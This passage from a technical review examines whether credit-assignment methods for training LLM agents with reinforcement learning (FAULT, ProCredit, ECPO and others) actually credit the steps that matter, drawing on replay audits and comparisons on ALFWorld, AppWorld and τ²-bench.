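This raised Qwen3-4B's average score over three sets of benchmarks from 67.1 with GRPO to 72.9, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's from 59.3 to 66.5. Training the agents took about as many GPU-hours as GRPO, but the meter has to be trained first.

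The number of remaining tokens before a step includes the step's own tokens. If the recorded models usually wrote a 50-token search at some point, making that search reduces the expected number of remaining tokens by about 50, even if none of the models needed it. Recordings in which models answered directly would reduce this error, because the meter's estimate before the search would be lower. But if all the recorded models take the same unnecessary step, that step will look like progress.

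### Comparing the methods

| Method | What it needs | What it costs | Spurious steps it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in predicted success | Many scored attempts to train the predictor | Training a value function; more memory if it reads other attempts | Repeated steps that the predictor mistakes for progress |
| Hindsight likelihood | The final state and the policy's token probabilities | About 8% of training time | Wasted steps in successful attempts; irrelevant steps that left a trace in the final state |
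| Influence on the answer | The model's probabilities for its final answer | 1.4 to 4.2 times GRPO's training time per token | Steps that only raise confidence; harmful steps in successful attempts |
| Judge labels | A reliable judge that can read the relevant steps | About 1.9 times GRPO's time per step in *TRIAGE*; $316 to $1,607 per 100 steps in *DRACO* | Sensible-looking steps whose results the agent ignored or did not need |
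| Predicted remaining work | Recorded attempts by several models | Training the meter, then about as many GPU-hours as GRPO | Wasteful habits that the recorded models share |

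## Do these credit methods find the steps that matter?

Most published credit methods raise benchmark scores, but few researchers have checked whether the credit goes to the steps that matter. Where they have checked, the match between credit and those steps is weak or depends on another model's judgment of which steps matter. Controlled comparisons also suggest that some of the gains have causes other than better credit assignment.

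A higher score does not show that a method credited the right steps, because the gain could also come from less noisy updates or from learning on groups that GRPO ignores. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) adds that signals such as state changes can correlate with later success without showing that a step contributed to it. Even if a method's credit matches the measured usefulness of steps, that match may not be what improved training. Testing this requires retraining with the same credit moved to other steps.

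### An audit by replay

In *Credit Without Ground Truth*, Haiyue Zhang (2026) measured how useful steps in ALFWorld were by re-running them. (This is not the Zhang who wrote the survey on dividing up credit.) Zhang tested four points in each of 43 recorded attempts by Qwen2.5-7B, 172 in all. At each point, Zhang ran 16 continuations from the agent's original action and 16 from each of four alternative actions. A step's measured usefulness is the success rate after the original action minus the average success rate after the alternatives. A second, independent set of runs brought the total to 27,520 continuations.

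The table compares the full second set with the first set at different sizes:

| Continuations per action in the first set | Correlation in size (Pearson) | Correlation in rank (Spearman) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.236 | 0.236 |
| 3 | 0.436 | 0.283 |
| 8 | 0.620 | 0.300 |
| 16 | 0.736 | 0.330 |

With more continuations, the two sets agreed much better on the size of the effects but only a little better on their order. A few large effects that reproduce can produce a high correlation in size, even if the order of many small ones changes each time. That is probably what happened here, since Zhang could distinguish only 3 of the 172 effects in the second set from zero.

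The test for a nonzero effect was strict because it combined five separate confidence intervals. Even if all 80 continuations from a point failed, the interval would run from about −0.28 to +0.28. Failures were common in the 30 attempts that had originally failed, where repeating the agent's action led to success only about 4 percent of the time.

The order was more reliable within a single attempt. Of the 150 pairs of points that tied in neither set, 103 had the same order in both. Another 108 pairs tied in at least one set.

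### What the scores tracked

Zhang then compared two kinds of credit with earlier measurements of how useful each step was, which used three continuations per action. One came from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge, which marked each step −1, 0 or 1. The other was hindsight credit adapted from HCAPO, which scores how likely an action looks given the final state. For each attempt, Zhang calculated the rank correlation between the credit scores and the measured usefulness.

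The median correlation was 0.114 for the judge across 32 attempts and 0.019 for hindsight credit across 37. Shuffling the scores within each attempt rarely produced a median as high as the judge's (adjusted p = 0.0024), so the judge's correlation is unlikely to be due to chance. The median for hindsight credit was not clearly above chance (adjusted p ≈ 0.31). The shuffles do not rule out the possibility that the judge merely gives higher scores to certain kinds of action or to a certain stage of the attempt.

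A second comparison subtracted the correlation obtained after shuffling each attempt once. The median difference was +0.026 for the judge and −0.103 for hindsight credit, and both intervals included zero. One shuffle is a noisy control, so this result does not refute the judge's weak alignment.

Noisy measurements also limit what this test can show. At the 172 points, the three-continuation measurements had a rank correlation of only 0.063 with the second 16-continuation set, so even a perfect judge would probably have had a low correlation. The judge's median correlation with the 16-continuation measurements was 0.775, but Zhang could calculate a correlation for only 13 of the 43 attempts, and the median's interval ran from 0 to 0.775.

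### Choosing where to change course

A credit score could still be useful if it shows where a failed attempt went wrong. For each of the 30 failures, Zhang picked the point with the lowest score and chose the alternative action that had succeeded most often there in the first set of continuations. Zhang then used the second set to measure how well that action worked, so that lucky results in the first set would not inflate the estimate.

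| Point where the action changes | Success with the original action | Success with the chosen alternative | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest hindsight credit | 1.7% | 10.2% | 8.5 |
| Lowest judge score | 5.4% | 10.4% | 5.0 |
| One random choice | 3.8% | 6.9% | 3.1 |
| Average of all four points | 4.1% | 7.9% | 3.8 |

Changing the action at the point selected by hindsight credit raised the success rate by 8.54 points (interval 0.6 to 20.6) compared with repeating the original action there. The original action is repeated because the first failure may have been bad luck. This comparison shows that the new action helped, but not that the selected point was a good place to intervene.

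To test how well hindsight credit chooses where to intervene, Zhang compared the success rates of alternative actions at different steps, using the same rule to choose the action. Alternatives at the step with the lowest hindsight credit succeeded 3.33 percentage points more often than those at a random step, with an interval from −2.1 to 13.3, so the method may have a useful advantage or none. The gains in the last column differ by more, partly because hindsight credit picked steps where the original action did especially badly.

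Picking the point where the model was least confident in its action worked exactly as well on average as using hindsight credit, and the two methods picked the same point in 23 of the 30 failures. Removing outcome information from the hindsight score did not change the recovery rate.

The audit covers one environment, one policy and adapted versions of the two credit methods. Zhang also ran a short training pilot with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that initially solved 77 of 128 tasks. After six updates, it solved 70 when trained with hindsight information and 72 when trained without it. In the hindsight run, rewards differed within only 7 of the 96 groups, so the pilot had little chance of detecting a benefit.

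### Penalties on decisive errors

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *My FAULT*, provide better evidence that a method can locate errors. Their method, FAULT, works as follows:

1. The agent reviews its finished attempt and lists its errors, giving each a type, a step number and an exact quotation.
2. The training program rejects any error whose quotation does not appear in the cited step.
3. A regression estimates which types of error distinguish failures from successes at the same task, and gives each type a price.
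4. The program divides a limited penalty among the cited steps according to these prices.

A separate model read 300 failed attempts from FAULT's training and 300 from GiGPO's, without seeing the penalties each method had assigned to the steps. In each attempt, it marked the earliest step whose correction would most likely have led to success. FAULT had put its largest penalty on that step in 82 attempts, and GiGPO in 21. Every attempt had 30 steps, so choosing a step at random would match in about 10 of the 300 attempts.

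A model judged which step to mark, and Zhu and colleagues did not re-run the attempts with that step corrected. FAULT and the judge both look for visible mistakes, which may not be the steps that changed the outcome. In the *InT* experiment, for example, a faulty step did almost no harm compared with what the policy would usually have written.

FAULT also penalizes waste in successful attempts, and 62 percent of those attempts received some penalty. During training with FAULT, valid actions for which the environment returned "Nothing happens" fell from 3.0 to 1.7 percent of all steps, while under GRPO from the same starting model they rose from 2.6 to 3.8 percent. These results are consistent with FAULT discouraging spurious steps, but each figure comes from a single run.

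A 4-billion-parameter model trained with FAULT completed 91.0 percent of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 80.6 percent for GiGPO from the same starting model. Better placement of the penalty may explain part of that gain, but FAULT can also learn from groups in which every attempt fails. It found a usable difference in 95 percent of groups, compared with 72 percent for GiGPO. An earlier version that spread the penalty over every step reached 77.6 percent, but it also used a different penalty scale and had a failure when updating its prices. On short search tasks, GiGPO scored higher than FAULT, at 46.5 percent compared with 43.8 percent.

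### How a wrong ranking can still train well

Training can improve even when a method ranks the steps of an attempt wrongly. Suppose the credit for action a after history h is

U(h, a) + b(h)

where U is the action's contextual utility compared with the policy's usual behavior, and b depends only on what happened before the action. Like GRPO's baseline, b is the same for every action the agent could take at that point, so it cancels out of the average update.

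Suppose an attempt contains a decisive search with a utility of +0.4 and a later, useless search with a utility of zero. If b is 0 at the first search and 1 at the second, their credits are 0.4 and 1, so the useless search ranks higher. But b would also have added 1 to the credit for not searching at the second point, so on average the update favors neither choice there. It still favors the decisive search at the earlier point.

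Zhang also makes this point, citing Sutton and colleagues (1999). A poor ranking in the audit therefore does not show that a method trains badly. But the argument applies only to errors that are determined before the agent acts. Hindsight credit and FAULT's penalties depend on the action and on what followed, so their errors can change the average update. Even a b that leaves the average update unchanged can slow down or speed up training by changing the amount of noise.

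### Credit per turn and per token

The same argument complicates the results of Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*. Their method reruns a task's acceptance tests after every turn. Let Φₜ be the share of tests passed after turn t, T the last turn, and R the outcome reward. The return at turn t is

Gₜ = R + 0.5 × (Φ_T − Φₜ₋₁)

The training program subtracts the mean return over all turns of all attempts at the task. It then adds a GRPO advantage calculated from each attempt's total score, R + 0.5 × Φ_T.

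Suppose an agent has to change one alarm and switch off two others. It reads the list, changes the first alarm, switches off one of the others and stops. The returns for these four steps are 0.33, 0.33, 0.17 and 0. Reading the list gets the same return as changing the alarm because both steps come before the same progress. A second, unnecessary reading before that change would also get 0.33, so the method does not distinguish useful lookups from useless ones.

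Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 models on AppWorld, with three runs per method. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed:

| Where progress enters the credit | 4B | 9B | 35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (GRPO) | 66.3 | 72.8 | 75.0 |
| The attempt's total score | 65.4 | 74.8 | 76.4 |
| Each token | 63.2 | 74.6 | 78.5 |
| Each turn | 71.5 | 78.2 | 78.7 |

They conclude that the gain comes from crediting progress to the turn where it occurs. But Gₜ is the attempt's total score minus 0.5 × Φₜ₋₁, so it differs between turns only in the subtracted term. Φₜ₋₁ is fixed before the agent acts at turn t, so that term is a case of b(h) and on average cannot favor one action over another. The gain over using the total score alone could instead come from lower noise, or from the second advantage, which makes the updates larger and changes how much each group counts.

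The version with credit per token does change the average update, because the amount it subtracts depends on what the agent does. For token k of a turn with n tokens, it subtracts k/n of that turn's own progress reward, so the return for the last token includes none of the progress that the turn made. If the agent sets an alarm, the tokens that specify the time may get less credit than the words before them. The 8.3-point gap at 4 billion parameters shows that this way of dividing the reward works badly, but other ways of giving credit per token might not.

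Ma and colleagues also tried discounting later rewards by 5 percent per turn, which penalizes every extra turn. Completion fell by about 3, 10 and 14 points at the three model sizes. On hard tasks, the 9-billion-parameter model averaged 24 turns instead of 31, and its success rate fell from 19.4 to 9.8 percent. The model evidently dropped some necessary turns.

### Moving the credit to random steps

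The most direct way to test where a method places credit is to give the same amount of credit to randomly chosen steps. Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Targeting*, did this on τ²-bench, where an agent handles customer requests in a simulated shop and a program checks the final database. In each repetition, they collected one batch of attempts and made a single update from it under each credit rule. The score is the average share of required database changes that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model made on new tasks.

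| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.522 |
| Reward for complete success only, credit on every turn | 0.484 |
| Reward for partial progress, credit on every turn | 0.563 |
| Reward for partial progress, credit on turns that made progress | 0.510 |
| Reward for partial progress, credit on random turns | 0.513 |

Crediting only the turns that made progress worked no better than crediting random ones, and both did worse than crediting every turn. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to coverage, or how many of the necessary steps receive credit. In 98 percent of attempts, all the measurable progress came from one turn, usually the final change to the database. But success required five to eight tool calls, including looking up the customer and the order. Crediting only the last call gives the model no direct signal about the lookups.

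This differs from subtracting b(h). If a lookup always receives zero credit, training neither reinforces nor discourages it, whether or not it helps, whereas ProCredit still credits it with later rewards. The two papers are therefore easier to reconcile than they seem. On BFCL, a function-calling benchmark, Zhou and colleagues tested a rule that credits each turn with the progress still to come. It scored 4.5 points higher (interval 0.3 to 8.7) than a rule that credits only the steps whose effects the checker could detect.

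Uniform credit also gave each attempt more total credit than the concentrated rules did. To separate the effect of the amount of credit from the effect of its placement, Zhou and colleagues trained ToolACE-2-8B, a model specialized in tool use, with the same total credit under every rule. The model scored 4.8 points lower when all the credit went to one turn than when it was spread over every turn. Spreading the credit over the steps visible to the checker reduced the gap to 1.7 points, and including every tool call eliminated it.

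The comparison of targeted and random credit on τ²-bench is imprecise, with an interval of −0.07 to +0.10 for the difference. All the experiments with real models stop after one update, and "turns that made progress" is a crude target. In a simulation, targeted credit overtook uniform credit once the checker could verify about four fifths of the necessary steps, so better step labels might make targeting worthwhile.

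Zhou and colleagues also retested four trained models in a new batch, a check that is relevant to much of this literature. The scores changed by between −0.04 and +0.16, which could be more than the differences between credit rules, so they compared only models tested in the same batch.

### Lucky actions

Credit can also fall on the wrong action because that action was sampled too few times. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough*, describe a state in ALFWorld that eight attempts reached. Seven took action A, and six of those succeeded. The other took action B and also succeeded. With a return of 1 for success and 0 for failure, GiGPO compares the attempts within that state and gives B a credit of +0.38 and A an average of −0.05, although one success is weak evidence about B.

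Their method, ECPO, makes two corrections. It pulls each action's average return toward the average for the state, more strongly when there are fewer attempts. It also reduces all the step credit at a state when attempts that took the same action ended differently. In this example, the first correction does little by itself because ECPO then rescales the differences between actions. The second multiplies the step credit by about 0.02, leaving B with +0.03 and A with −0.01.

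A 1.5-billion-parameter model completed 92.7 percent of ALFWorld tasks when trained with ECPO and 87.5 percent when trained with GiGPO. On WebShop, its success rates were 71.9 percent with ECPO and 64.6 percent with GiGPO. ECPO's gains were smaller for a 7-billion-parameter model, at 1.1 points on ALFWorld and 2.3 points on WebShop.

An unlucky B would have received a large penalty instead, so much of the error averages out over many groups. ECPO therefore probably helps mainly by reducing noise, which requires no new information about which steps matter. Li and colleagues did not test a version that reduced the step credit by the same amount at random states. That test would show whether it matters where ECPO makes its reductions.
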